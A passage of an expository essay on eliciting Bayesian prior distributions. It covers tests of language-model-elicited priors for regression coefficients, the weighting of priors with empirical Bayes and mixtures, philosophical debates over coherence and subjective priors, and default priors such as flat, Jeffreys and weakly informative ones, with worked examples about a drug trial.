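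Hobor and colleagues then corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. This method measures the errors, relative to the stated widths, on some questions with known answers, and widens the remaining ranges to match. The team describes the typical correction as a two- to fivefold expansion, but under their formula the new ranges extend two to five times the original full width on each side of the estimate, which makes them four to ten times as wide. Coverage then came close to 95% in most cases.

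The correction needs at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, and an analyst with one question about a new drug has none. In the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says his impression of the research is that no mathematical correction works consistently for people, although some psychological techniques might help a lot.

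### Priors for regression coefficients

Regression coefficients are a harder test than population statistics, because nobody observes them directly. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked three language models for priors on the effects of predictors of heart disease and concrete strength. The priors from all three models had the right direction for every predictor, including a higher risk of heart disease for men and weaker concrete with extra water.

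Each model proposed a moderately informative set of priors and a weakly informative one. ChatGPT and Gemini centred their weakly informative priors on zero, so those priors favoured neither direction. On the heart data, all three put 60% or 65% confidence in the moderately informative set. Riegler and colleagues compared the priors with what the data alone suggested, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

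D = ∫ q(θ) ln[q(θ)/p(θ)] dθ

where p is the prior and q is the approximate distribution of the estimate from the data. D is large when the prior gives little probability to values that the data favour. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average was 4.04 for the moderately informative priors and 1.55 for the weak ones, and for Claude Opus it was 2.15 and 1.07. Both models had therefore preferred their worse set. ChatGPT showed the reverse pattern because its weak priors were extremely wide. Disagreement with one dataset does not prove a prior wrong, as Riegler and colleagues note, but many of the moderately informative priors were so narrow that they hardly overlapped with the data.

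In the most thorough test so far, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (November 2026), Zou and Liu asked language models for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient in a regression. They fitted the regression to 20 observations, measured its prediction error on the remaining data, and repeated this for 100 random splits. They compared the elicited priors with the best of several standard priors centred on zero, most of which adapt to the data, whereas many earlier tests had used weak alternatives.

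| Data | Error with best standard prior | Error with language-model prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The New York priors came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and their advantage had disappeared by 100 observations. The other priors came from Claude Opus 4.7. A few extreme houses caused the poor result on the real California data. Without those houses, the language-model prior was slightly better than the standard ones.

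On 18 more datasets, chosen by a rule written in advance, the elicited centre reduced the error on six by 1.7% to 7.4% and made little difference on eight. It increased the error on the other four by 9% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data was generated.

The gains came from the predictors' names. When Zou and Liu replaced the names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude returned the same uninformative prior every time. Memorised data can't explain the New York result, because the sales took place after the model's training. In three made-up physics and economics problems, Gemini gave the right sign for every predictor that mattered and zero for every one that didn't, but got the sizes wrong. The uncertainty was much less reliable than the signs. Depending on the dataset, the models' 95% ranges contained from 10% to 100% of the true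 coefficients.

### Why asking twenty times did not help

Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers from a model was no closer to the truth than a single answer. They tested this only on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so larger models might behave differently. Averaging should help if the errors are independent, but the errors they measured were strongly correlated. The correlations were generally 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the prompt and models from different companies, though some between companies were as low as 0.89.

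Treating such answers as independent creates false certainty. Suppose every draw is centred 0.5 above the truth, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying 20 such densities without weights leaves the centre unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.5/√20, or about 0.11, so the truth goes from one standard deviation away to about 4.5. With weights that sum to one, as in ordinary logarithmic pooling, the standard deviation would stay at 0.5.

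Much of the shared error arises because the models tend to give the effect of each predictor on its own, whereas the regression coefficient measures its effect with the others held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms usually cost more, but mostly because they are larger. Among houses of the same size, an extra bedroom may add little to the price. On the partly simulated California data, this kind of mistake accounted for 97% of the squared error in the centres. It may also explain why all three models in Riegler and colleagues' study overstated the effect of age on heart disease, since maximum heart rate, another predictor in that regression, falls with age. Zou and Liu tried rewording the prompt and adjusting the answers mathematically, but neither solved the problem.

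The probabilities a language model states may not even be consistent with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by the stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Some did, and how often depended strongly on whether the questions were asked in one conversation or several. If the answers change with the setting, it is hard to say which of them represents what the model "believes".

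### Letting the data set the scale

When people or language models state a prior, its centre is often informative even when its stated uncertainty is unreliable. There are exceptions, such as the beef estimate and the four datasets on which Zou and Liu's priors made results worse. Still, the pattern suggests keeping the centre and using the data to determine how much weight to give it.

Suppose, for example, that the analyst in the drug trial keeps the doctor's mean of 30% but ignores the stated width. The total α+β, which is the size of the imaginary earlier experiment, is then unknown. For each possible total, the analyst can calculate p(y), the probability that the prior gave to observing 12 responders out of 20.

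| Imagined patients, α+β | Prior | Probability of 12 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Beta(0.6, 1.4) | 3.1% |
| 4 | Beta(1.2, 2.8) | 3.4% |
| 6 | Beta(1.8, 4.2) | 3.3% |
| 20 | Beta(6, 14) | 1.8% |

The probability is highest at about four imagined patients, so the analyst uses Beta(1.2, 2.8). Statisticians call this way of choosing a prior empirical Bayes, or type-II maximum likelihood. The posterior is then Beta(13.2, 10.8), with a mean of 55%, and the probability that the drug helps more than half of patients rises from 26% to about 69%. Under its rule, the hospital would now keep the drug.

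One parameter gives little information about the right scale, as the similar figures in the first three rows show. A regression with several coefficients gives more, because each coefficient allows another comparison between the elicited centre and the data. Zou and Liu give a formula for p coefficients whose predictors are standardised and uncorrelated. If the noise variance is σ² and there are n observations, the estimated variance of the prior is

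τ² = (average squared gap between data estimates and elicited centres) − σ²/n

or zero if the result is negative. The subtracted term is the gap that sampling noise alone would produce, and the remainder is attributed to errors in the elicited centres. The final estimate moves from the elicited centre towards the data by the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). With σ² = 1 and 20 observations, the noise term is 0.05. If the average squared gap is 0.08, then τ² is 0.03 and the estimate moves 37.5% of the way to the data. If the average squared gap is 0.5, it moves 90% of the way.

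In Zou and Liu's tests, letting the data set the prior's scale limited the damage from bad priors. On an air-quality dataset, the elicited prior increased the error by 17.5%, and this method cut the increase to 4.3%. On a test with randomly chosen coefficients, it reduced the harm about fourfold, though that harm was measured against a standard prior that suited the test unusually well. Where the elicited centres were good, the method lost some of the benefit, with errors 0.5% to 2.5% higher than with the scale elicited from the model.

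The more serious problem is that the method can understate uncertainty. Suppose that 6 of the 20 patients had responded, exactly the doctor's 30%. The probability of that result keeps rising as α+β grows, so the method would make the imaginary experiment infinitely large. The posterior would then put all its probability on a response rate of exactly 30%, which 20 patients can't justify. The analyst has used the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it, and has treated the chosen scale as known. In Zou and Liu's regressions, 90% intervals made this way contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset, compared with 89% to 94% with flat or weak priors.

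A prior whose width comes from the data also no longer describes what anyone knew before the study. The doctor set the prior's centre in advance, but its weight, expressed as a number of imagined patients, came from the trial data. It is better understood as a regularizing prior and judged by the quality of the estimates it produces.

An analyst can keep the prior independent of the data by building in doubt about the expert before seeing the data. The analyst can give the scale its own prior distribution and average over it, or mix the elicited prior with a weak one, using starting weights fixed in advance. With a mixture, Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards whichever component predicted the data better. In Zou and Liu's external tests, a mixture of this kind kept the error within 7.5% of the best option in all 40 comparisons, while a rule that either accepted or rejected the elicited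 prior outright was up to 13.9% worse. Choosing the starting weights still requires a judgement about how far to trust the expert.

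## The argument over whether a prior can express what someone knows

Better questions and better pooling of judgments can improve an elicited prior, but some critics think that a probability distribution is the wrong form for what a person knows, or that it requires more than anyone can honestly supply. The case for priors begins with arguments that a rational person's uncertainty must take the form of probabilities.

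### The case from betting and from logic

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring people's beliefs by the bets they would accept. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if the new drug's response rate exceeds 50%, and another pays £1 if it does not. The doctor names a price for each and must buy or sell at that price. If the prices are 40p and 70p, a bookmaker sells the doctor both tickets for £1.10 and pays out £1 whatever happens. If they are 40p and 50p, the bookmaker buys both for 90p and collects £1. Only prices that add up to £1 protect the doctor from a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Beliefs that allow no Dutch book are called coherent.

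Coherence also governs conditional beliefs, which is how Bayes' rule comes in. Suppose the doctor gives a trial a 50% chance of success and, if it succeeds, gives the drug an 80% chance of approval. The probability of both must then be 40%. If the doctor prices a £1 ticket on both at 30p, the bookmaker makes three trades:

- buy that ticket from the doctor for 30p;
- sell the doctor, for 80p, a £1 ticket on approval, with a refund if the trial fails;
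- sell the doctor, for 40p, a ticket that pays 80p if the trial succeeds.

The bookmaker gains 10p whether the trial fails, the trial succeeds and the drug wins approval, or the trial succeeds and the drug is rejected.

Leonard Savage reached a similar result in 1954 from preferences between gambles. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that if you would prefer one gamble to another knowing that an event happens, and also knowing that it doesn't, you prefer it without knowing which. Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that people whose choices satisfy all the axioms behave as though they had a probability for every relevant state of the world and chose the gamble with the best average result. On this account, a consistent person already has a prior, even if they have never written it down.

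Under all these theories, two people with the same information can hold different priors. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held instead that they should assign the same probabilities, because each state of information fixes one distribution. On his view, someone who knows only that a die has six faces has no reason to favour any of them and should give each a probability of one-sixth. Jaynes built on a 1946 theorem by another physicist, Richard Cox, which derives the rules of probability from conditions that any consistent numerical measure of plausibility should meet.

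Most knowledge has no such symmetry. On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one commenter was certain that his car was longer than he was and shorter than its garage, which put it between 6 and 20 feet. He proposed a normal prior with a mean of 13 feet and a standard deviation of 7. Another commenter objected that this curve puts about 30% of its probability on lengths the owner had ruled out. A curve confined to 6 to 20 feet avoids that problem, but many such curves fit the two facts, just as more than one fitted the doctor's quartiles. Jaynes's thesis needs a further rule to pick the curve, and Binmore doubts that an adequate theory of such probabilities is possible.

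### Coherent beliefs can be badly wrong

Coherence requires only that beliefs fit together. The cautious doctor's Beta(6,14) is coherent, and so are the optimist's Beta(14,6) and a prior that puts 99% probability on the drug curing nearly everyone. Binmore imagines a roulette player who feels lucky and bets consistently on that feeling. Her probabilities satisfy Savage's axioms just as well as the true odds do. She will probably lose money to the casino in the end, but this is not a Dutch book, because her loss isn't guaranteed.

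The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler make the same point in *Rationality of Belief*. They describe a student who satisfies Savage's axioms and updates by Bayes' rule, but whom we would still call delusional. They add that reason can't determine whether someone should like the smell of tobacco, but it does rule out the belief that smoking is harmless. They also point out that a theory that begins with a prior cannot describe how people form one.

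Binmore questions whether consistency should always come first. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. The betting argument also assumes that the doctor must take one side of every bet, whereas most people can decline.

Savage valued coherence as a way to find mistakes. When Maurice Allais showed him in Paris that his answers to a set of choices were inconsistent, he revised them. He expected people to make snap judgements, look for conflicts and adjust until none remained. A prior reached this way takes a good deal of work, and it may change if the work continues.

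### Why not write down the posterior?

Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, offer a short argument against the idea that a prior simply records what its owner believes. It has three premises:

1. If people could generally state a distribution that captured their beliefs before seeing data, they could also do so afterwards.
2. People who could do it afterwards would have no need of Bayes' rule.
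3. They do need it, because nobody can look at a complicated dataset and write down the right posterior.

People therefore generally cannot state beforehand a distribution that captures their beliefs. Gelman allows exceptions such as coin flips, where the probability comes from physics.

The first premise is the weak one. Gelman and Yao themselves cite O'Hagan's answer from 1994, that Bayesian methods break a problem into smaller pieces when it is too complicated to solve by intuition. The doctor may have a good idea of how similar drugs have performed without knowing how far 12 responders out of 20 should shift that expectation. One of Gelman's commenters compared the prior to an axiom and the posterior to a theorem. Nobody thinks that proving theorems is as easy as stating axioms. O'Hagan's answer requires only that people judge the pieces better than they judge the whole, which matters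 because experts' ranges for single quantities often miss the true value.

So the argument doesn't show that useful priors are impossible. It works better against the view that a prior can't be criticized because it is, by definition, its owner's opinion. If we don't trust people to report a posterior, we have no reason to treat their priors as infallible. In *What's wrong with Bayes*, Gelman complains of people who refuse to check their models "because subjectivity".

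In *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2012) argues that it is odd to value a client's prior but not trust the client to reason from it. Mathematically, the statistician could just as well show the client the data, elicit a posterior and calculate the prior backwards, which Senn calls "downdating". Suppose the doctor sees that 12 of 20 patients responded and offers a posterior of Beta(22,18), with a mean of 55%. Subtracting the 12 responders and 8 non-responders leaves a prior of Beta(10,10), centred on 50%, but the doctor had said 30%. Either one of the two opinions or the reasoning between them is wrong, and checking for coherence does not show which.

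Gelman and Yao see it as a virtue that analysts can reason from the prior to the posterior and back. When the posterior is unbelievable, the analyst looks for the fault in the prior or the model. But the analyst can only use Bayesian inference this way by accepting that the first prior may be mistaken.

### Knowledge doesn't come as parameters

The doctor's knowledge of similar drugs consists of remembered patients, published trials and some pharmacology. This knowledge stays the same when the analyst picks a different model, but the prior changes. If the analyst adds patients' ages to the model, for example, an intercept and a slope replace the single response rate θ. If the parameters and their meanings change with the model while the knowledge does not, a distribution over parameters is at best a translation of that knowledge for one model.

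Few defenders dispute that. Gelman, who is among those who treat the prior as one more modelling assumption, accepts that all such assumptions are approximate. In his example, a person steps on a scale whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, and the analyst gives the person's weight a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. Nobody believes this prior, which puts half its probability on negative weights, but it does no harm because the scale is so precise. Knowledge can also enter a model outside the prior. In *Red State Blue State*, a study of American voting, Gelman used flat priors throughout and drew on his knowledge of politics to choose predictors such as region and average income.

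A commenter who called himself a pragmatic subjectivist replied that making an assumption for convenience still requires believing it is close enough to the truth. That seems right, and the analyst can test the belief by asking what data the assumptions predict. I. J. Good called this the device of imaginary results in 1950. For example, a Beta(6,14) prior and a model of twenty independent patients together give a 3.5% probability of 12 or more responses. If the doctor finds that too low, the prior or the independence assumption may be wrong, and this one prediction can't show which. The test therefore checks the model and prior together, and passing it doesn't show that the prior alone expresses what the doctor knows.

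Translating knowledge into a prior is much easier when the knowledge is a record of similar cases. William Jefferys, another participant in Gelman's discussions, imagines a baseball player with 15 hits in his first 45 times at bat, an average of 0.333. From past players, Jefferys recalls that a reasonable prior is a beta distribution with a mean of 0.24 to 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.035 to 0.040. A prior in the middle of those ranges has the same weight as about 130 earlier times at bat and lowers the estimate of the player's average to 0.268. Jefferys would bet on a number like that over 0.333. Binmore exempts such priors from his criticism when similar ones have worked well in similar settings.

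### One prior for everything

Past batting averages supply a prior for one narrow problem. *The trouble with Bayes*, a draft essay posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asks how a Bayesian could be consistent across all problems. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* can be set out like this:

1. An analyst who makes up a model and prior for each new problem could have made up others and reached other conclusions.
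2. To escape that arbitrariness, a subjective Bayesian must derive every local prior from a single prior that contains everything they know.
3. Nobody has written such a prior, or encoded more than a tiny part of their beliefs in one.

If so, no real analysis has the consistency that made the subjective approach attractive.

The essay's example is a computer program that predicts whether lymphoma patients will survive for five years. Nobody can explain how it works, but it correctly predicts the outcome for 990 of 1,000 new patients. With a flat prior on its accuracy, the posterior is Beta(991,11), and the 99% credible interval runs from about 98% to just over 99.5%. But the accuracy depends on the biology of the disease and the formula inside the program, and a consistent Bayesian's beliefs about both already imply a distribution for it. The essay's guess is that this distribution would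 look very different from the simple interval, though nobody could calculate it. Even a simpler version, with a prior over how survival varies with patients' characteristics, has so many unknowns that the data may hardly change a natural-looking prior.

Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, notes that Savage himself limited his theory to "small worlds", where people can always think through the possibilities before they act. In a large world, they must sometimes wait to deal with a problem until it arises, and Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory there. To remove every inconsistency, a person would have to consider in advance each piece of information that might ever arrive, which is possible in a casino but not in science. Isaac Newton, for example, could not reasonably have been expected to allow for the possibility that speeds near that of light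 don't simply add together.

Gelman and Yao are content with local models that analysts replace when they fail. They call a model "a tool for learning, not a suicide pact". They argue that no single model could anticipate its successors. If each model on a list is built to handle a case that defeated the one before, no model on the list handles all the failures. They draw a metaphor from Georg Cantor's proof that any list of the real numbers leaves some out.

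This is sensible advice, but it gives up part of the original claim. Before the trial, Beta(6,14) commits the doctor to forecasting that if 12 of 20 patients respond, the next one has a 45% chance of responding. If 12 do respond, the doctor might decide that the prior was too narrow and raise the forecast to 55%. A bookmaker who knew this would happen could pay the doctor 45p before the trial for a ticket worth £1 if the next patient responds, refundable unless exactly 12 of the 20 respond. After 12 responses, the bookmaker could sell the ticket back for 55p. Adding a side bet on the trial's result would guarantee the bookmaker a profit whatever happened, which is called a Dutch book. This strategy fails if nobody foresees the revision, as when it comes from a new idea, but even then the doctor has not simply followed Bayes' rule.

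Senn argues that de Finetti's theory does not allow going "back to the drawing board". If any conceivable result would make you want to change your prior, the prior was already wrong, even for the results that would have left you content with it. The theory therefore rules out model checking. Gelman and Yao accept that revising models conflicts with logical consistency, one of the usual justifications for Bayesian inference. They keep the method but drop the idea that a person's prior, once stated, settles how they should respond to all future evidence.

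### An ideal nobody can reach

Some defenders of Bayesianism treat it as an ideal without asking people to carry it out. *Against strong bayesianism* (2023) separates the weak view, that Bayesian methods are often the right tool, from the strong view, that they define ideal rationality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, holds a version of the strong view. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, he treats the coherence theorems as a standard for judging behaviour but rejects the idea that everyone should run Bayesian updates in every situation.

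A commenter on the LessWrong draft compares the ideal to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine that no real engine can beat. Being unable to build one is no reason to doubt thermodynamics. The commenter concedes that a prior for the real world is almost impossible to construct, and recommends frequentist tools where they work. LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* page lists Solomonoff induction as a candidate for the ideal. This method spreads its prior over all computable explanations of the data and favours short ones. The page describes it as theoretically optimal but "impossible to use directly".

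A 2025 LessWrong post, *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, examines whether the theorems support even this much. The post considers the complete class theorems the best argument for Bayesianism. Under certain conditions, these show that for any decision procedure there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well whatever the truth is. But the Bayesian procedure may use any prior, including one that represents nobody's knowledge. For example, a procedure that always estimates the response rate as 30%, whatever the data, is useless. Statisticians still call it admissible, because no other procedure is as accurate when the rate really is 30%, so none can be at least as good for every possible rate. The post also notes that Richard Cox's original theorem doesn't cover a single roll of a die, and that later versions need extra assumptions.

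The author would rather require that a reasoner approach the truth as data accumulate and that 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time. A coherent prior guarantees neither. If we draw many response rates from the doctor's Beta(6,14) prior, simulate twenty patients for each and calculate the doctor's 95% credible intervals, 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate. If the true rate is always 60%, only about 60% of them will. The doctor expects 95% coverage in both cases.

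One commenter on the post replied that priors far from the truth come mostly from misusing the method, and that frequentist methods can be misused too. The post's author answered that a subjectivist's prior is whatever the person believes, which may not be near the truth. Experts' record on seed questions supports the author on this point.

The Carnot comparison also fails as a guide to choosing a prior, because no calculation turns what the doctor knows into the ideal one. An engineer can calculate an engine's ideal efficiency from two temperatures (for 500 and 300 kelvin, it is 1 − 300/500, or 40%) and see how far a real engine falls short. Even if an ideal prior exists, the doctor can't tell how close Beta(6,14) comes to it.

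### Balanced evidence and no evidence

The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so a person with strong evidence on both sides of a question and a person with no evidence may both answer 50%. Gelman (2006) illustrates this in *The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip* with a fight between the world's greatest boxer and its greatest wrestler. Someone who gives the boxer a 50% chance does so out of ignorance, while the same figure for a coin toss comes from long experience with coins. The probability alone does not show this difference in knowledge.

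A full prior distribution can show how much evidence lies behind a probability. Suppose a doctor has no experience with one drug and gives its response rate a Beta(1,1) prior, while a long record on another drug justifies Beta(50,50). Both priors give the next patient a 50% chance of responding, but a run of successes would raise that chance much more under the first prior than under the second.

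| Prior for the response rate | Chance that the next patient responds | The same chance after 10 of 10 respond |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 92% |
| Beta(50,50) | 50% | 55% |

The fight happens only once, but news can have a similar effect. Learning that wrestlers won the last three such contests should change your forecast for the fight but not for the coin.

This answers the charge that precise probabilities can't represent the difference, but it doesn't show that an ignorant person has a precise distribution. Beta(1,1) gives a 25% chance that more than three-quarters of patients respond, and Beta(0.5,0.5), which is also centred on 50%, gives 33%. An ignorant person has no reason to prefer one to the other. If the doctor has to act before any new data arrive, the difference in how the data would change the priors may not affect the decision. Some statisticians therefore represent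 weak knowledge by a set of distributions.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) argues that any method that assigns degrees of belief adding up to 1 will tend to give high probability to certain false hypotheses. For example, the doctor's posterior after the trial was Beta(18,22). If the true rate is exactly 45%, the claim that it lies outside 44.5% to 45.5% is false, yet this posterior gives that claim a probability of about 95%. A Bayesian can fairly answer that nobody would ask about that range without already knowing the truth. The problem is serious only if a false hypothesis that matters in practice also gets a high probability, which has to be checked case by case.

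### Strong opinions and evidence

The statistician David Cox, no relation to the theorem's author, objected to priors for a different reason. In *A Statistical Scientist Meets a Philosopher of Science* (Cox and Mayo, 2011), a published conversation with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, he mentions a group of surgeons who are convinced, "maybe to probability 0.99", that an operation works. Cox is happy for knowledge to shape the model and the questions, but he rejects using the 0.99 as evidence when nobody has asked where it came from. Mayo quotes the passage about the surgeons in a response to Gelman's *Ethics and the Statistical Use of Prior Information*.

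Treating conviction as prior information is dangerous because Bayes' rule puts it on the same scale as data. Suppose surgeons give a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, that an operation works, and a trial then gives a result that is twenty times as probable if it doesn't. The odds fall to about 5 to 1, and the surgeons still report an 83% probability that the operation works. That might be reasonable if their 0.99 came from a well-documented record, but if it came from professional pride, the published figure hides a strong negative result. Cox concluded that on contentious questions of public policy, statisticians should leave prior opinions out of what they present.

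Gelman (2012), in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics*, replies that nobody can avoid assumptions. To reconstruct past temperatures from tree rings, researchers need to know how trees grow and how the measurements were made. Cox's own best-known method, Cox regression for survival times, usually assumes that the effects of different factors add up on a particular scale. That assumption can affect the result as much as a prior, and analysts often adopt it by convention. Ignoring outside knowledge can also mislead, as the beautiful-parents survey showed.

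The reply shows that a ban on prior information would be unworkable, but it doesn't justify treating the surgeons' conviction like every other assumption. Assuming additive effects doesn't obviously favour the operation, and other researchers can test that assumption with enough data. The surgeons' 0.99 favours the conclusion they want, and readers can't examine its source. In a comment on Gelman's piece, Mayo calls it trivial that science involves human judgement. She judges a method by whether it includes stringent checks against error.

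Gelman suggests a compromise for topics such as tree rings, which is to use knowledge about the measurements but exclude outside estimates of the answer. He thinks this won't work when the data are too weak to support a conclusion on their own. He also jokes that a Bayesian wants everybody else to be a non-Bayesian, since he would otherwise have to divide out their priors before starting his own analysis. In the example of the twenty patients, researchers can avoid this problem by reporting that 12 responded, so that readers can combine the result with their own priors.

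### Priors that nobody believes

Senn mainly objects to analysts who claim the advantages of a prior that expresses knowledge and then use something else. Many applied papers, he writes, open by praising the Bayesian ability to combine all sources of information and then assume that any analysis with a prior must be good. Mayo (2012), in *How Can We Cultivate Senn's Ability?*, summarizes the pattern as people doing something very different from a subjective Bayesian analysis and giving the credit to the Bayesian ideal.

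Senn's example is a 2005 paper by Lambert and colleagues on meta-analysis, the combination of results from several trials. They compared thirteen priors for the variance of a treatment's true effect across trials. Senn argues that none of these priors could be what the researchers believed, because each was set without regard to the size of the effect. A large effect can vary much more between trials than one close to zero. The paper's introduction mentions the "philosophical advantages" of the Bayesian approach, but Senn thinks only priors that somebody holds have those advantages.

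Senn proposes testing anyone who claims to be fully Bayesian by asking them to carry out a meta-analysis with a single trial. One trial contains no information about variation between trials, so that information has to come entirely from the analyst's own beliefs. Most analysts would rather wait for more trials, and Senn doesn't blame them. He doesn't object to subjective Bayesian methods as a practical tool, but he rejects the claim that a method must be the right one to use because it is perfect in theory.

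In a comment on Gelman's 2012 piece, the statistician O'Rourke describes a biologist who was delighted that the prior in an analysis contained everything known about how a drug's protein structure interacts with the body and how the body eliminates the drug. O'Rourke asked to see the prior and found that it was equivalent to data on one patient who had survived for 16 months.

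## What is used in place of expert judgement

Many analysts never ask an expert for a prior. A systematic review in *On the Prevalence and Appropriate Use of Data-Model-Based Informative Priors*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that researchers had relied largely on the default priors in their software and seldom specified informative ones. Other analysts, particularly in drug development, build the prior from the results of earlier studies. Both approaches reduce the role of personal opinion but don't eliminate it.

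### Flat on one scale only

The simplest default is a flat prior, such as the colleague's Beta(1,1) for the response rate θ. Many models use the log odds of response instead, and a prior that is flat in the rate is not flat in the log odds. The flat prior assigns 1% probability to rates between 50% and 51%, and the same to rates between 98% and 99%, but the first interval covers 0.04 in log odds and the second covers 0.70. The density in log odds is therefore much lower over the second interval. This density equals θ(1−θ), a bell-shaped curve with its peak at zero log odds.

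A prior that is flat on the log odds has the opposite problem. If the analyst makes every value between −10 and 10 equally likely, 54% of the probability goes to response rates below 1% or above 99%. This implies that the drug probably works in almost everyone or almost no one, which few people who chose the prior to express ignorance would accept. The FDA warns sponsors, the companies that run trials, to look for such unintended implications when they design a study.

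The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. It uses the Fisher information, I(θ), which measures how sharply the data can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. For n patients it equals n/(θ(1−θ)). Jeffreys' prior is proportional to its square root:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ) ∝ θ^(−1/2) × (1−θ)^(−1/2)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Beta(0.5,0.5). Switching to log odds multiplies √I(θ) and any probability density by the same factor, so an analyst who applies the rule to the log odds and converts the result back to rates gets the same curve.

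Beta(0.5,0.5) is still a definite claim about the drug, since it puts 41% of its probability on response rates below 10% or above 90%. It also depends on when the researchers planned to stop the study, which can't affect what anyone knew about the drug. If they had planned to enrol patients until the twelfth response, instead of stopping at twenty patients, Jeffreys' rule would have given a prior proportional to θ^(−1) × (1−θ)^(−1/2). *Inferential Models* (2026) describes a related problem with correlations, where the rule can conflict with updating on one batch of data after another. According to the paper, such priors often produce excellent answers, but analysts shouldn't present them as objective knowledge.

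Another default is the reference prior, which maximises the expected difference between prior and posterior. In a model with one parameter, it is usually the same as Jeffreys' prior, but with several parameters it can depend on which one the analyst cares about most. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) considers all three defaults for one medical model, because conjugate priors are hard to justify when there is little prior information.

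For the twenty patients, the choice of prior hardly matters. The posterior mean is 59.1% with a flat prior on the rate, 59.5% with Jeffreys' prior, and 60% with a prior that is flat over all log odds. The choice matters more for rare events. If none of the twenty patients has a serious side effect, the estimated risk is 4.5% with the flat prior and 2.4% with Jeffreys' prior. The prior that is flat on the log odds gives no estimate, because the area under the posterior curve is infinite.

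### An 84% probability from a noisy result

A flat prior can also produce overconfident conclusions when nobody disputes the scale. Gelman and Yao imagine an experiment whose estimate of a treatment's effect is exactly one standard error, s, above zero. Most researchers would call this weak evidence, since the 95% interval runs from about −s to 3s, and noise alone would produce an estimate at least this high 16% of the time. With a flat prior, however, the posterior is normal with mean s and standard deviation s, so the probability of a positive effect is 84%. An analyst who took that figure seriously would bet on a positive effect at odds of 5 to 1.

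Gelman and Yao suggest that a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s may be more reasonable. This prior carries as much information as the data, so the posterior mean is s/2 and the posterior standard deviation falls to s/√2, or about 0.71s. Zero is then 0.71 posterior standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of a positive effect is 76% (odds of about 3 to 1).

| Prior standard deviation | Probability of a positive effect, estimate of 1 standard error | The same, estimate of 2 standard errors |
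|---|---|---|
| Infinite (flat) | 84% | 98% |
| 10s | 84% | 98% |
| s | 76% | 92% |
| s/2 | 67% | 81% |

Replacing the flat prior with a very wide one makes no visible difference. The correct row depends on the true effects that experiments study. If those effects follow the normal distribution with standard deviation s, then 76% of experiments with an estimate of s have a positive effect. Someone who bet on a positive effect in each of these experiments, staking £5 to win £1, would lose an average of 44p per bet.

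The suggested prior comes from the way researchers plan studies. They usually enrol just enough people to detect the effect they hope for, which is often larger than the true effect, so true effects tend to be about as large as s or smaller. This is a generalisation about research rather than about the treatment. Doubling the number of patients would reduce both s and the width of the prior by about 30%, even though nobody would have learnt anything new about the treatment.

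The biostatistician Frank Harrell applies a similar criticism to frequentist analysis. Harrell (2024) explains that in a simple trial with one planned look at the data, the flat-prior probability of a positive effect largely matches one minus the one-sided p-value. Suppose individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, so that a difference of 3 between groups would be enormous. A normal prior with a standard deviation above 4.45 makes a difference larger than 3 more likely than a smaller one, and a flat prior favours large differences even more strongly. The criticism applies to anyone who reads the p-value as a statement about the probability of an effect, but not to a frequentist who uses it only to control error rates, because that use doesn't assume such a prior.

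### What a weakly informative prior encodes

Typical effect sizes are a better basis for a default prior than the standard error is. Gelman (2015) cites the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and Charles Poole, who note that effects in their field typically lie between −1 and 1 on the log-odds scale. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 puts 95% of its probability in that range. If 30% of patients respond without a drug, this prior implies that the response rate with the drug is very probably between 14% and 53%.

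Such a prior does more than limit the size of the effect. It is centred at zero, so it makes harm as likely as benefit, which few people would believe of a drug that has done well in earlier trials. The normal curve's thin tails also give only about a 1 in 30,000 chance that the drug raises the response rate from 30% to above 76%. Doctors have seen a few breakthroughs that large, so an analyst who wants the prior to be weaker than actual knowledge might double the standard deviation to 1, which raises the chance to 2.3%.

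Priors that look weak one at a time can together imply extreme predictions. Suppose a model predicts response from ten standardised patient characteristics, each with a coefficient whose prior standard deviation is 2.5. If the average patient has an even chance of responding, the log odds for a patient one standard deviation above average on all ten have a prior standard deviation of 2.5 × √10, or 7.9. There is then a 56% prior probability that this patient's chance of response is below 1% or above 99%.

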